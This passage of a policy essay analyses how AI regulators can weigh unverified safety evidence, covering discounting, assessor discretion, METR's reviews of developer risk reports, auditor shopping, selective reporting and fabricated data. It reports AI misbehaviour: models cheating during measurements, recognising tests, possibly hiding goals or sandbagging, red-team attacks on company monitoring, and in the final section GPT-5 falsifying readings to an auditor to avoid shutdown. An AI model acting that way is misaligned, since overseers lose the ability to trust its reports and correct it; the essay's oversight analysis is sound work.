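An AI regulator faces the same limit if it guarantees that its own test will approve at most 5% of unsafe systems, whatever the developer's report says. Giving the report partial weight then can't help the regulator approve more safe systems. Kopp‐Schneider and colleagues conclude that researchers who want to use outside data need a standard other than strict control of false successes. A regulator could instead weigh the harm of approving an unsafe system against the harm of rejecting a safe one,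 but it should say openly that a convincing report may make its own test easier to pass.

### Making partial weight useful

Partial weight is more useful when the regulator has more than two options. For example, it could allow general release at 90%, release to a limited number of monitored users at 80%, and supervised trials at 75%. A reported pass would then lead to general release at *m* = 0, limited release at 0.25 and a trial at 0.5. An error near a threshold matters less under this scheme, because the developer moves up or down one step instead of getting full approval or none. A trial can also produce evidence that the regulator can verify. The scheme works only if the regulator can enforce the limits, and it gives little protection if even a supervised trial could cause a catastrophe.

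Partial weight also matters when there is other evidence. At *m* = 0.5, a reported pass raises the chance that a system is safe from 70% to 79%. Suppose the system also passes a short test run by the regulator, and that pass has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. By itself, it would raise the chance from 70% to 78%. Neither pass alone is enough for approval, but together they raise the chance to 85%, which is above the threshold. A regulator that excluded the report would have refused the system.

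Multiplying the ratios like this is valid only if the two results are independent. A second report from the same developer wouldn't be independent of the first, because one lie could explain both.

Discounting can also help the regulator decide where to inspect. At *m* = 0.5, a reported pass leaves the probability of safety at 79%. If the regulator inspects the records, there is an 84% chance that it will find the pass is genuine, which raises the probability to 92%. Otherwise it will find that the system failed, and the probability falls to 13%. Either result gives the regulator a clearer answer. Checking a report is less urgent for a system at 40%, which would often stay below the threshold even if the report proved true.

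### Limiting the weight of behavioural tests by law

Seth and Sankarapu propose writing some of these limits into law. Legal texts would state what behavioural tests and documents can establish, and would set different standards for different claims to reflect the audit gap in verifiers' access. The proposal doesn't set a numerical discount, but in effect behavioural tests could count fully towards a claim about bias and only a little towards a claim that a model has no hidden objective.

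One objection is that regulators of aircraft and medical devices already act on probabilities from tests. The reply is that engineers understand comparatively well how those products fail, and that physics or chemistry limits the conditions they operate in, while nothing similar yet limits frontier AI. This is a good reason to distrust tests for hidden objectives, but a less convincing reason to distrust behavioural tests in general.

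Kaur's calculations show how much the weight of a clean test varies. They compare an unsafe model, which produces harmful responses at a given rate, with an acceptable model, which produces them half as often:

| Unsafe model's rate of harmful responses | Likelihood ratio of a clean run of 520 prompts | Clean prompts needed for a ratio of 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 13.7 | 458 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.3 | 4,602 |
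| 1 in 10,000 | 1.03 | 46,049 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.003 | 460,514 |

The harm rates are assumptions, and the calculation treats prompts as independent, which overstates how much evidence real tests provide, because many of their prompts are variations on each other. But the differences are large enough to remain even if the estimates are far off. A uniform legal limit on the weight given to behavioural tests would undervalue strong evidence about common harms and, unless it was extremely strict, overvalue weak evidence about rare ones.

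The limit should also apply only to reassuring results. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, one harmful response nearly doubles the odds that the model is the unsafe one, while 520 prompts with no harmful response barely change them. A law that gave little weight to all behavioural tests would therefore discount a harmful response, the most informative result such a test can produce.

Seth and Sankarapu also say they would change their minds if, for example, evaluators could within two or three years routinely catch models with hidden objectives before release using behavioural tests alone. Because tests may improve, legislators could write into the statute only the principle that a test counts as evidence for a claim if it can distinguish that claim from its opposite, and leave the list of tests and claims to guidance that the regulator can revise.

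If no method can support a claim, Seth and Sankarapu would rather narrow the claim than accept a weaker substitute for proof. Kaur's figures show what a narrower claim might look like. A developer whose model gave no harmful response to 520 independent prompts can say with 95% confidence that the model would respond harmfully to fewer than about 1 in 174 prompts of that kind, but not that the model is safe.

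## Local discretion: leaving the decision to the assessor

A regulator can write guidance about a type of evidence only if it knows something about that type. When the evidence is unfamiliar, or cases vary too much for one formula, the regulator can instead leave the decision to the assessor handling the file.

The two inspectors who read the same email log differently had this discretion because nobody had written a rule. A regulator that deliberately grants discretion can limit it and find out afterwards how its assessors used it.

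### What a discretion rule has to settle

The regulator first has to define what evidence assessors may rely on. It might let them accept a developer's own log for a customer-service agent but require independent evidence for a system that controls medical equipment. Without such limits, an assessor who accepts every plausible file is in effect applying a permissive default, and the regulator might not notice.

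Assessors should also have to record their reasons. An inspector who accepts the email log could note who was able to alter it, which parts she couldn't check, why she believed it anyway, and whether she would have decided differently if it were false. Reviewers could use the last point to choose which files to examine closely, because it matters less whether a log is genuine if the decision didn't depend on it.

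Someone then has to review the assessor's decision. A senior colleague might read every approval that depended on unverified evidence, along with a random sample of refusals. If only approvals were reviewed, assessors would learn that refusing is safer for their careers. The reviewer also needs to see the evidence itself, because an assessor's written reasons can be sensible even when the evidence is forged.

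The regulator also has to decide whether one assessor's decision binds the others. Binding decisions give developers consistent answers, but a single lenient assessor can then decide for everybody. Without them, two offices can treat the same log differently. As a compromise, the regulator could let a second assessor depart from the first decision if they give written reasons. Once several assessors have accepted the same kind of record for the same reasons, the regulator knows enough to write a general rule about it.

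### Why an assessor might know better

An inspector who has dealt with a company for years may know things that a regulator can't write into a rule, for example that the company's logs have always matched what she found on site, or that one of its managers signs whatever he receives.

In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan studied how much such knowledge is worth. They worked with the environmental regulator of the Indian state of Gujarat, which normally decided for itself which industrial plants to inspect. In the experiment, the regulator doubled the inspection rate for a treatment group of plants but had to assign the extra inspections at random. Compliance in that group rose only slightly. The random inspections found fewer extreme polluters than the inspections officials chose themselves.

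The economists fitted a model to the results to separate the effect of extra inspections from the effect of removing discretion. They estimated that half the plants would normally get less than one inspection a year, while those officials expected to be dirtiest might get ten. They also estimated that inspections chosen by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. The threefold difference depends on the model, because the experiment didn't compare the two kinds of inspection in separate groups. They also found that the regulator's information about pollution was poor, and that better monitoring would reduce emissions further.

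The officials in Gujarat used their discretion to decide where to look, and inspectors then took measurements. The study is therefore good evidence for letting AI assessors choose which developers' reports to verify, but much weaker evidence for letting them believe reports that nobody verifies.

Another reason for discretion is that new kinds of evidence can make a written method obsolete. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, didn't rely on its standard time-horizon estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated so often. If a regulation had required the standard method, the assessor would have had to use a figure that METR itself considered unreliable.

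Assessors may also need discretion when excluding evidence would cause immediate harm. Synapse Labs, an Indian research company, ran studies for drug makers to show that their generics worked in the body like the original medicines. Inspectors found irregularities in its data, and in March 2024 the European Medicines Agency confirmed its recommendation to suspend medicines that had no adequate supporting data from elsewhere. But some of those medicines were critically important in some EU countries, for instance because patients had no alternative. National authorities could postpone suspending these medicines for up to two years, and the makers had to supply new data within one year.

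The national authorities could grant an exception, with a deadline, if their own patients needed more time, but they could not decide for themselves whether to believe the Synapse studies. An AI regulator could copy this arrangement if, for example, hospitals depended on a system whose test records turned out to be unreliable. Each hospital inspector could allow supervised use for a few months while the developer repeated the tests, but could not treat the old records as valid.

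### What METR took on trust

AI evaluators already rely heavily on their own judgement. OpenAI describes its independent assessments as open-ended testing, in which each team applies its own methods. METR has described in some detail how it decides what to believe.

In August 2025, METR assessed whether GPT-5 posed a risk of catastrophic loss of control. The model's test scores would have been misleading if it had underperformed on purpose. METR used an AI system to review GPT-5's written reasoning, which helped METR conclude that deliberate underperformance was unlikely. It also asked OpenAI to complete an "assurance checklist". According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the answers increased its confidence that the measured capabilities and monitoring results weren't misleading, but the report doesn't give a figure for the increase.

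Asking the developer makes sense because it knows things an evaluator can't see, such as whether it trained a model to keep suspicious thoughts out of its written reasoning. But on Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale, a company's own answers are grade 0 evidence, the easiest kind to falsify. Lucas Sato of METR said in an online comment that METR left specific language and further details of the checklist out of its public report, and that none of the redactions affected its conclusions. Still, a regulator who reads the public version can't judge whether the questions were precise enough to make an evasive answer difficult.

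METR saw much more when it reviewed Anthropic's case for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* argued that the model was very unlikely to act on its own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe, such as by secretly corrupting safety research. The argument relied partly on an alignment assessment, in which simulated scenarios, monitoring and other checks had found no evidence that the model consistently pursued dangerous goals.

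For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic supplied the unredacted report and a draft of its own internal review, and answered more than two dozen questions. METR rated each main claim separately on the clarity of the evidence, the quality of the reasoning and whether METR agreed. It labelled its objections by severity and marked those settled in private correspondence. A regulator could require similar records from its own assessors, because they let a reviewer see where a conclusion depends on the developer's word.

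METR agreed that the assessment had found no evidence of dangerous goals, but was uncertain about Anthropic's further claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment. The dispute was about the assessment's sensitivity, meaning how likely it was to catch a problem if there was one. Anthropic had generated new test scenarios for each run, partly so that the model wouldn't recognise them. METR expected that models could still tell the scenarios were artificial, and wanted Anthropic to investigate how this affected the models' behaviour.

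METR also listed several examples of misaligned behaviour that the assessment hadn't caught, including 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated during METR's own measurements, compared with 5 for the previous model. METR cautioned that it had used different infrastructure and detection procedures for the two models. None of the examples showed a dangerous hidden goal, but they suggested that the assessment might have missed other things too.

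Despite these objections, METR agreed with Anthropic that the overall risk was very low but not negligible. METR would have been less confident if the public hadn't already been using the model for weeks without major incidents. That record is useful evidence from outside the company, though it is weaker if the model hides its goals. Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model could in principle avoid noticeable misbehaviour for many months after release, although it considered this very unlikely for models at or below the current frontier.

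Some of METR's smaller judgements depended on what Anthropic told it privately. Anthropic had used an older Claude model to check whether its training tasks rewarded seeking power. The check failed to run on 4% of the tasks, but Anthropic said that those tasks didn't seem more worrying than the rest in a basic human review. Based on this and other information about the check, METR downgraded its objection from significant to minor. METR dropped another objection after Anthropic wrote that the model generally reasoned openly about its cheating in one test. The review doesn't mention METR reading the transcripts.

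A private disclosure could also make METR more doubtful. Anthropic admitted that its tests of whether the model could secretly complete suspicious side tasks had methodological problems, and that the model's true performance was probably lower than reported. METR became slightly less worried about this ability but slightly more inclined to suspect that Anthropic's other experiments had undetected problems. An assessor who discounted developer-run tests by a fixed amount could not have made that second adjustment.

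### A survey of sixteen employees

METR also had to decide how much a small staff survey proved. Anthropic had asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Three initially thought it likely and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic contacted these five to clarify their answers, then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

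In its March review, METR worried that the follow-up might have pressured the five employees, but it accepted that all of them had changed their answers. When METR was writing its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), published in May, Anthropic told it that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations. It had no reason to think that Anthropic had applied strong pressure, but it had initially accepted a description that turned out to be wrong.

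METR could see a larger flaw in the survey's questions. The lowest available answer, "unlikely", covered any probability under 50%, so sixteen employees who each thought the chance was 40% would have produced the same result as sixteen who thought it was zero. Employees also learned from the survey's title and introduction that Anthropic would use the results to decide whether the model needed the stricter ASL-4 classification, which METR thought might influence their answers.

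METR concluded that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate but still agreed that the model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports of such automation. With only the evidence in Anthropic's original report, it would probably have disagreed. Discretion let METR reach a reasonable conclusion that the developer's evidence didn't support. A regulator that allows this should record both the assessor's agreement and the inadequacy of the developer's evidence, so that the developer can't later cite the approval as proof that its survey was good enough.

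Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trusts alignment assessments less than METR does. It points out that METR's risk report on several companies also relies on these assessments being reliable. Redwood acknowledges that METR is more uncertain about them than the companies are, but argues that they are less reliable than developers claim. If one regulator hired METR and another hired Redwood, they might get different answers about the same model.

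METR's more recent guidance, *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, includes a guide to analysing a developer's internal incidents and whether training may suppress evidence of worse misalignment. An evaluator who follows this guide therefore has to ask how the developer trained the model before treating a low number of incidents as reassuring. Another guide covers whether a developer's internal agents could do serious harm without anyone catching them.

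Evaluators have begun to test some of these safeguards themselves. METR's *Updates* page describes two three-week exercises in 2026. In one, a METR employee attacked part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems. In the other, a METR employee and a Redwood employee attacked OpenAI's monitoring. Both exercises uncovered new vulnerabilities that an evaluator would have been less likely to find by only reading the companies' descriptions.

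### What developers could keep out of print

When an assessor relies on private evidence, outsiders have to trust the assessor, so it matters how freely the assessor can speak. Anthropic removed text from its public report if it thought publishing it would directly increase the risk of misuse or reveal commercial information without enough public benefit to justify it. It also asked reviewers whether the redactions were appropriate.

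METR read all five redacted passages. Anthropic had labelled four as intellectual property and one as a matter of public safety. METR thought that publishing them would harm Anthropic without helping the public much, although it thought the company could have released part of one passage with little harm. METR's review helps readers who can't see the text, but it didn't cover whether Anthropic should also have published what it said in private correspondence.

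Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was so similar to Opus 4.5 that the older model's good record was reassuring. METR had private information about changes in the new model's scale and training, and thought they might be too large for that argument to give strong assurance. When Anthropic reviewed the text before publication, METR reworded its objection to reveal less about those changes. Readers can see that METR disagreed, but they don't have the information to check who was right.

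Anthropic could also have vetoed the entire review, but METR could tell the public that the review was under way, so people would have been able to notice if it disappeared. OpenAI had similar power over METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text, and the company had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and METR did not change its conclusions or tone. It still warned the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

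Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, and to non-public information about how they used and monitored those models, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The companies had no right to approve the publication. METR concluded that AI agents inside such companies could plausibly start small unauthorised operations but couldn't make them highly robust against attempts to stop them.

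The companies could still withdraw silently until they had approved the use of their non-public information. They could also redact or anonymise that information, and METR told readers about a redaction only if it considered the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions. METR acknowledged that its need for good working relationships affected these choices. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment.

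Withdrawals and vetoes can mislead the public even if every published sentence is true. Suppose evaluators complete 20 reviews, 10 favourable and 10 unfavourable, and companies block 6 of the unfavourable ones. Readers would see 14 reviews, 71% of them favourable, when the real figure is 50%. METR's reviews don't report that any company used its veto. Silent withdrawals are harder to rule out because, by design, nobody outside would know about them. A regulator could solve this by requiring evaluators to register each assessment when it starts and to publish at least its outcome.

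### Choosing a lenient assessor

Even if each assessor is fairly careful, developers can easily exploit discretion when they can choose among several assessors. Suppose there are five assessors, and each has a 20% chance of accepting a particular weak file. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all five refuse it is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. A developer who can try them all therefore has about a 67% chance that at least one will accept it.

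Such a search also makes the resulting certificate less informative. In the running example, 70% of systems are safe and the regulator requires an 80% chance of safety. Suppose unsafe systems come with weak files and safe ones with strong files, which each assessor accepts 90% of the time. If developers keep trying until somebody accepts, and nobody learns about the refusals, the results are:

| Assessors a developer can try | Weak files accepted | Strong files accepted | Likelihood ratio of a certificate | Chance that a certified system is safe |
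| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20% | 90% | 4.5 | 91% |
| 2 | 36% | 99% | 2.75 | 87% |
| 3 | 49% | 99.9% | 2.0 | 83% |
| 5 | 67% | Nearly 100% | 1.5 | 78% |
| 10 | 89% | Nearly 100% | 1.1 | 72% |

With five assessors, a certificate is no longer enough for approval, even though none of them has lowered their standards. A regulator that sees only the certificate can't tell whether the first assessor or the fifth issued it.

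Real assessors don't decide independently, and this can make the problem better or worse. If all five use the same method and would make the same mistake, the chance of getting a weak file accepted stays at 20% after a second attempt. If instead four assessors always refuse weak files and the fifth always accepts them, the average acceptance rate is still 20%, but a developer who knows the fifth assessor's reputation succeeds every time.

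In 2012, the journalist Deborah Cohen reported in the *BMJ*, a medical journal, on an undercover test of this weakness in the European market for medical devices. Manufacturers there choose and pay a private certifier, and a certificate from any certifier lets them sell throughout the EU. Reporters from the *BMJ* and the *Daily Telegraph* posed as representatives of a company with a new hip implant. The implant didn't exist, and its design file resembled that of a metal-on-metal hip that its manufacturer had recalled in 2010. A Czech certifier nevertheless indicated that it saw nothing in the design that would prevent approval.

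The investigation didn't measure how many certifiers would have accepted the implant, and the reporters never obtained a certificate. But one certificate was valid everywhere, so a manufacturer with a dangerous product needed only one lenient certifier, and the caution of the others would not have protected patients.

A regulator can limit this by requiring developers to disclose every assessor they have approached. The fifth assessor would then know that four others had refused and could read their reasons. The regulator could also make a refusal binding until the developer changed the system or produced new evidence. In the example, that would keep the acceptance rate for weak files at 20%, but it would also leave 10% of safe systems without approval, so their developers would need a right of appeal. An appeal to a colleague who started afresh would be a second attempt, raising the acceptance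 rate for weak files to 36%. The reviewer should therefore have to identify a mistake in the first decision before reversing it.

Random assignment works even if refusals stay secret, as long as the developer can't withdraw and draw another assessor. The developer then faces the average assessor, not the most lenient one.

### Who should choose and pay the auditor

Letting developers choose their auditors also affects how auditors behave, because an auditor who depends on developers for income may lose clients by being strict. Under several current proposals, governments would license private organisations to certify AI developers, and the developers would usually choose and pay their certifiers. Supporters argue that private verifiers understand the technology better than public agencies do, and that competition would keep their standards current. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire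 Their Own Referees* explains these arguments before criticising the idea.

In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Keller Scholl expects competition to favour speed and low cost instead. He compares the proposals to credit rating before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies to rate packages of loans, and if one agency wouldn't give the top rating, a bank could go to a more compliant competitor. An agency that refused would have lost business immediately, while the penalties for inaccurate ratings came years later and never threatened the agencies' survival.

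Customers often correct such incentives, because somebody who buys a building wants it to have passed a strict fire inspection. Scholl doubts that AI customers would demand strict audits, since much of the potential harm would fall on other people. He also doubts that auditors would worry enough about their reputations to be strict. The accountants of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, for example, paid a fine of only $745,000.

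Duflo and her colleagues tested a remedy for this conflict of interest in another experiment in Gujarat, reported in 2013 in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. The state required certain industrial plants to have environmental audits by private firms they chose and paid. The two-year experiment covered 473 plants, about half of which kept the usual system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Separate teams re-measured a sample of the auditors' readings, and in the second year the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

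Under the usual system, many auditors reported emissions just below the legal limit. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, while the re-measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. The plants they audited also reduced their pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, presumably because the owners could no longer count on a false report.

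This is strong evidence that the old arrangement corrupted auditors' reports, and that a regulator can do better. It is weaker evidence about the effect of payment alone, because the researchers changed how auditors were assigned, paid and checked all at once. A regulator that paid auditors centrally but never re-measured anything might get a smaller improvement.

The remedy also depends on a measurement that someone else can repeat. A second team can put its own instrument into a factory chimney, and a second AI auditor can repeat a test of whether a model writes attack code if the developer preserves the model and gives access. Nobody can re-measure whether a model has a hidden objective, so the regulator can't reward auditors for being right about it. Paying auditors independently would still remove a reason to reassure the client, but the regulator still wouldn't know which auditor was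 correct.

Scholl points out that random assignment would destroy the competition that is supposed to make private auditors innovate. In the second year in Gujarat, auditors could earn more by being accurate without having to please a client, which suggests a way around this problem. An AI regulator could assign auditors at random and pay more to those who find faults it has planted in test systems. The auditors would then compete to find problems, at least of the kinds the regulator knows how to plant.

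The alternative in AI Frontiers is to require developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer that underestimates a risk may have to pay for the damage, so it has a reason to examine safety evidence carefully. This could work well for harms common enough for insurers to price, such as an AI agent deleting customers' files. It would be less effective for a catastrophe that cost more than the insurer owned, because the insurer would go bankrupt and lose nothing further, however large the damage.

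An auditor can depend on a developer without being paid by it. METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, though companies provide it with model access and free usage. It still adjusted its multi-company report to protect its working relationships, because the companies could refuse to take part next time. A regulator could reduce that dependence by giving evaluators a legal right of access, so that a company couldn't shut them out in response to a critical review.

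## How manipulated evidence exploits a permissive default

Even an evaluator with a legal right of access would start from records the developer produced. Under a permissive default, a developer who wants to mislead the regulator only has to avoid looking suspicious. Stricter defaults block only some kinds of manipulation, partly because developers can mislead regulators with genuine records.

### Selecting the best result

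A developer can run a test several times and submit only the best result. In the running example, the test passes 95% of safe systems and 20% of unsafe ones. An unsafe system that takes five independent tests has a 1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67% chance of passing at least once, and a safe system is almost certain to. A regulator that sees one pass and assumes it was the only test will use a likelihood ratio of 4.75 and put the chance of safety at 92%. The correct ratio is about 1 / 0.67 ≈ 1.5, which puts the chance at 78%, just below the 80% needed for approval.

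The missing results would have shown that the system was almost certainly unsafe. If a system passes one test and fails four, the likelihood ratio is (0.95 × 0.05⁴) / (0.20 × 0.8⁴) ≈ 0.00007, which leaves about a 1 in 6,000 chance that it is safe.

A developer can run many tests and submit only the passes. This selection gets past a permissive default. It also gets past a rule that rejects unverified evidence, if the regulator checks each record separately, because the submitted passes really happened and attested hardware would confirm them. The regulator needs to know how many tests the developer ran, and the surest way to find out is to make developers register each test before they run it.

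Advance registration has to be specific. *Risk of bias and problematic trials* (Bramley, Hulman and Wanstall, 2024) examined 209 clinical trials submitted to the medical journal *Anaesthesia*. Researchers had registered 93% of the trials in advance, but had adequately registered the main outcome in only 79% of them, the secondary outcomes in 48%, and the analysis plan in 5%. Results that just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance were much more common than results that just missed it, which suggests that some researchers chose their outcomes or analyses after seeing the data. An AI developer could do the same if it had to register a test but not the scoring rule.

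Chatbot Arena, a popular ranking of AI models, has already faced a dispute over selective reporting. Its users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some developers could privately test many versions of a model there and publish the score of only one. They identified 27 versions that Meta tested privately before it released Llama 4, but they couldn't see their scores, so they don't know how much Meta gained.

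To measure the effect themselves, they entered two identical copies of a small model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

LMArena, which operates the ranking, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the gap between the identical copies was within the margin of error. It added that any developer may test several versions, subject to capacity, and that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. By its own analysis, a developer that tests 50 versions gains only about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and the gain disappears as new votes come in. LMArena also objected that Singh and colleagues had arbitrarily chosen the spread of scores in their simulation. The simulation deserves little weight in any case, because their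 paper gives its result as about 100 points from 10 versions in a summary box but about 50 points from 20 versions in the text, and these figures are hard to reconcile.

Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Several of the paper's authors disclose that they work for Cohere, whose models compete on the ranking. But the two sides' claims are more compatible than they sound. The identical copies had margins of error of roughly 21 points either way. If those are 95% intervals, a developer that entered 27 identical models and published the best score would overstate the model's true level by about 20 points on average. More votes per model would shrink both the margins and the overstatement.

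LMArena plans to mark a score as provisional if the developer tested more than 10 versions in parallel, until the released model has collected 2,000 new votes. A safety regulator could likewise retest the chosen version on new questions, which removes the part of the score that was due to luck. But a new test wouldn't reveal what happened to the other versions. Software blogger Simon Willison complained that LMArena's first reply ignored this point, arguing that the unpublished scores would help outsiders see how well a developer builds useful models. For a regulator, 26 unpublished failures would also be a reason to examine how the developer had fixed the 27th version.

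### Submitting many reports

A regulator that discounts each unverified report can still give too much weight to a large number of them. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a developer would report a pass whatever the test showed. By the formula for a single report, one reported pass has a likelihood ratio of about 1.6, which isn't enough for approval. If the regulator treats five such reports as independent and multiplies their ratios, it gets about 11, more than twice the 4.75 of a single verified pass.

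If one developer wrote all five reports, they aren't independent, because a dishonest developer will report five passes whatever the tests show. The probability of five reported passes is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.89 for a safe system and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.20⁵ ≈ 0.50 for an unsafe one, so the true likelihood ratio is only about 1.8.

| Passes reported, with no failures | Likelihood ratio if the regulator treats reports as independent | Likelihood ratio if one developer's honesty governs them all | Chance of safety, using the second ratio |
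| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 79% |
| 3 | 4.3 | 1.8 | 81% |
| 5 | 11 | 1.8 | 81% |
| 20 | About 16,000 | 1.4 | 76% |

After the first few reports, further passes make the developer less believable. A safe system fails this test 5% of the time, so an honest developer would report about one failure in 20 tests. Twenty passes in a row are more typical of a developer who reports a pass whatever the result.

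A regulator can avoid the mistake by applying one discount to everything that depends on the same source. The common source may be hard to see. For example, three outside laboratories might each write a favourable report based on logs that the developer supplied.

Local discretion also works less well when there is a lot of evidence, because assessors run out of time. An assessor can read all of 10 logs, but given 5,000 will read a few and rely on a summary. If the developer wrote the summary, it also influences which logs the assessor reads. Rejecting logs below a minimum grade works better, because 5,000 such logs count for no more than one.

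### Inventing the data

Readers can rarely spot invented data in a finished medical report. Carlisle (2020), in *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia*, looked for false data in 526 trials submitted to that journal, where he was an editor. For 153 of the trials, he had a spreadsheet of every patient's measurements, which he searched for copied blocks of values, impossible numbers and calculations that didn't add up. He found false data in 67 of these trials (44%), compared with 6 of the 373 trials without a spreadsheet (2%).

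The two groups differed from the start. At first, Carlisle requested spreadsheets only for trials that already looked suspicious. From 2019 the journal routinely requested them from the countries that submitted the most papers. But the share with false data hardly changed, going from half of the first 16 spreadsheets to about 43% of the next 137. Suspicion alone therefore doesn't explain the gap, although trials from the chosen countries may have differed from the rest. Carlisle also acknowledges that his classifications record his own opinion.

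Bramley and colleagues' later analysis covered many of the same trials. They classed 35 as problematic, meaning bad enough to justify retraction after publication, and patient-level data were available for all 35. These trials tended to have fewer authors, and each took place at a single hospital or centre. Otherwise the manuscripts gave no reliable sign that anything was wrong.

A developer's safety report is like a trial without its spreadsheet. An experienced assessor might notice a crude fabrication, but these results suggest that most fabrications would get past a permissive default, and past an assessor who has discretion but sees only the report. The closest equivalent to the spreadsheet is the transcripts and scores from every test run. Checking them takes time, as Carlisle spent more than 24 hours on one spreadsheet and sometimes found false data only on a second or third look.

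A rejected report can also be accepted elsewhere. Carlisle found that about a third of the trials with false data were later published, mostly in other journals. The journals had no official forum for sharing details of suspect papers, so the next editor had no warning. AI regulators in different countries would have the same problem unless they told each other which reports they had rejected.

A single invented result can distort a large body of evidence. In early 2021, the researcher Andrew Hill pooled several trials of ivermectin as a treatment for COVID-19. His first analysis suggested that the drug cut the risk of death by 83%, and the version he published suggested 56%. NEJM's *The Rise and Fall of Ivermectin* (2022), written by an editor of the journal that published the analysis, reports that the researchers behind the largest trial had repeatedly assured Hill that their data were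 sound. Shortly after publication, one of the trials turned out to be fraudulent.

Hill, Mirchandani and Pilkington (2022), in *Ivermectin for COVID-19*, then repeated the analysis. The suspect trial had reported a 92% reduction in deaths, compared with 4% in the trials with a low risk of bias. Without the suspect trial, the pooled benefit was 38%, with borderline statistical significance. When they also removed trials with a high risk of bias, it fell to 10%, which could easily be due to chance. A later meta-analysis, *The role of ivermectin in the prevention and treatment of SARS-CoV-2 infection*, also found no significant effect on deaths. Fraud therefore explains only part of the original mistake, because much of the remaining benefit came from weak trials that may have been honest.

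Suspect trials have affected other medical reviews too. *Publishers' Response to Post‐Publication Concerns About Clinical Research in Women's Health* describes a check of 374 trials in 18 reviews. The researchers judged 95 of the trials too untrustworthy to include. Excluding them changed 14 of the reviews, and in six it made an important difference to the conclusions or their implications. But the researchers did not prove fraud, so they may have excluded some genuine trials.

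Discounting reduces the effect of invented data only if the fabricator can't compensate for the discount. If a regulator counts each unverified test run as half a run, a developer that invents results can claim 2,000 runs instead of 1,000. A cap on the total weight of unverified runs, like the one implied by Reznik's formula for old data, would prevent this. But invented runs would still carry some weight unless the regulator rejected all unverified runs.

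### Fitting behaviour to the test

Sometimes the records are authentic and complete, but the product behaves differently when nobody is testing it. In 2015, US regulators accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that recognised the official emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust during normal driving.

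Volkswagen's laboratory results were genuine, so even a regulator that rejected all unverified evidence would have accepted them. This kind of manipulation can exploit any regulator that checks only whether test results are genuine. Regulators also need evidence from ordinary use, or from tests that the product can't distinguish from ordinary use.

An AI developer can fit a model to a test without writing software that detects the test. Singh and colleagues trained a model on varying amounts of data from Chatbot Arena and measured it on ArenaHard, a set of questions of the same type. As the share of Arena data rose from 0% to 70%, the model's win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks. LMArena objects that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the experiment doesn't show how much a model would gain on the Chatbot Arena ranking. The objection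 is fair, but safety tests often use fixed questions too, and a developer could train on similar questions without intending to deceive anyone.

AI models may also recognise a test themselves. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt at the UK's AI Security Institute to build tests that models wouldn't recognise. The researchers simulated coding sessions inside an AI company and asked models to tell the simulations from records of real use. On everyday coding tasks, the models did little better than guessing. But when the simulated task gave them a chance to sabotage safety research, they identified the test much more easily, often because the stakes were so high.

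More realistic software can't fully solve this problem, because a model can tell from the subject of the task that it is being tested. Souly and colleagues point out that this matters less if the model would meet the same high-stakes tasks in real use, since it would suspect a test there too.

Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage in any of the four models they tested: GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5. This is some evidence that those models didn't tend to sabotage safety research. But the researchers caution that a model might sabotage research only when it was highly confident that nobody would catch it, and their tests could have missed this.

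### When the AI system falsifies the record

An AI system that writes its own logs can falsify them without anyone at the company knowing. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* describes a test in which GPT-5 had to take measurements and report them to an auditor, and accurate readings could lead regulators to shut the organisation down. When the model's instructions stated its goal mildly, it reported a false value in 3% of runs. When they added that nothing else mattered, it did so in 21% of runs, and in most of those it kept up the deception during the audit. In one run, it invented a backup refrigerator and a temperature reading for it.

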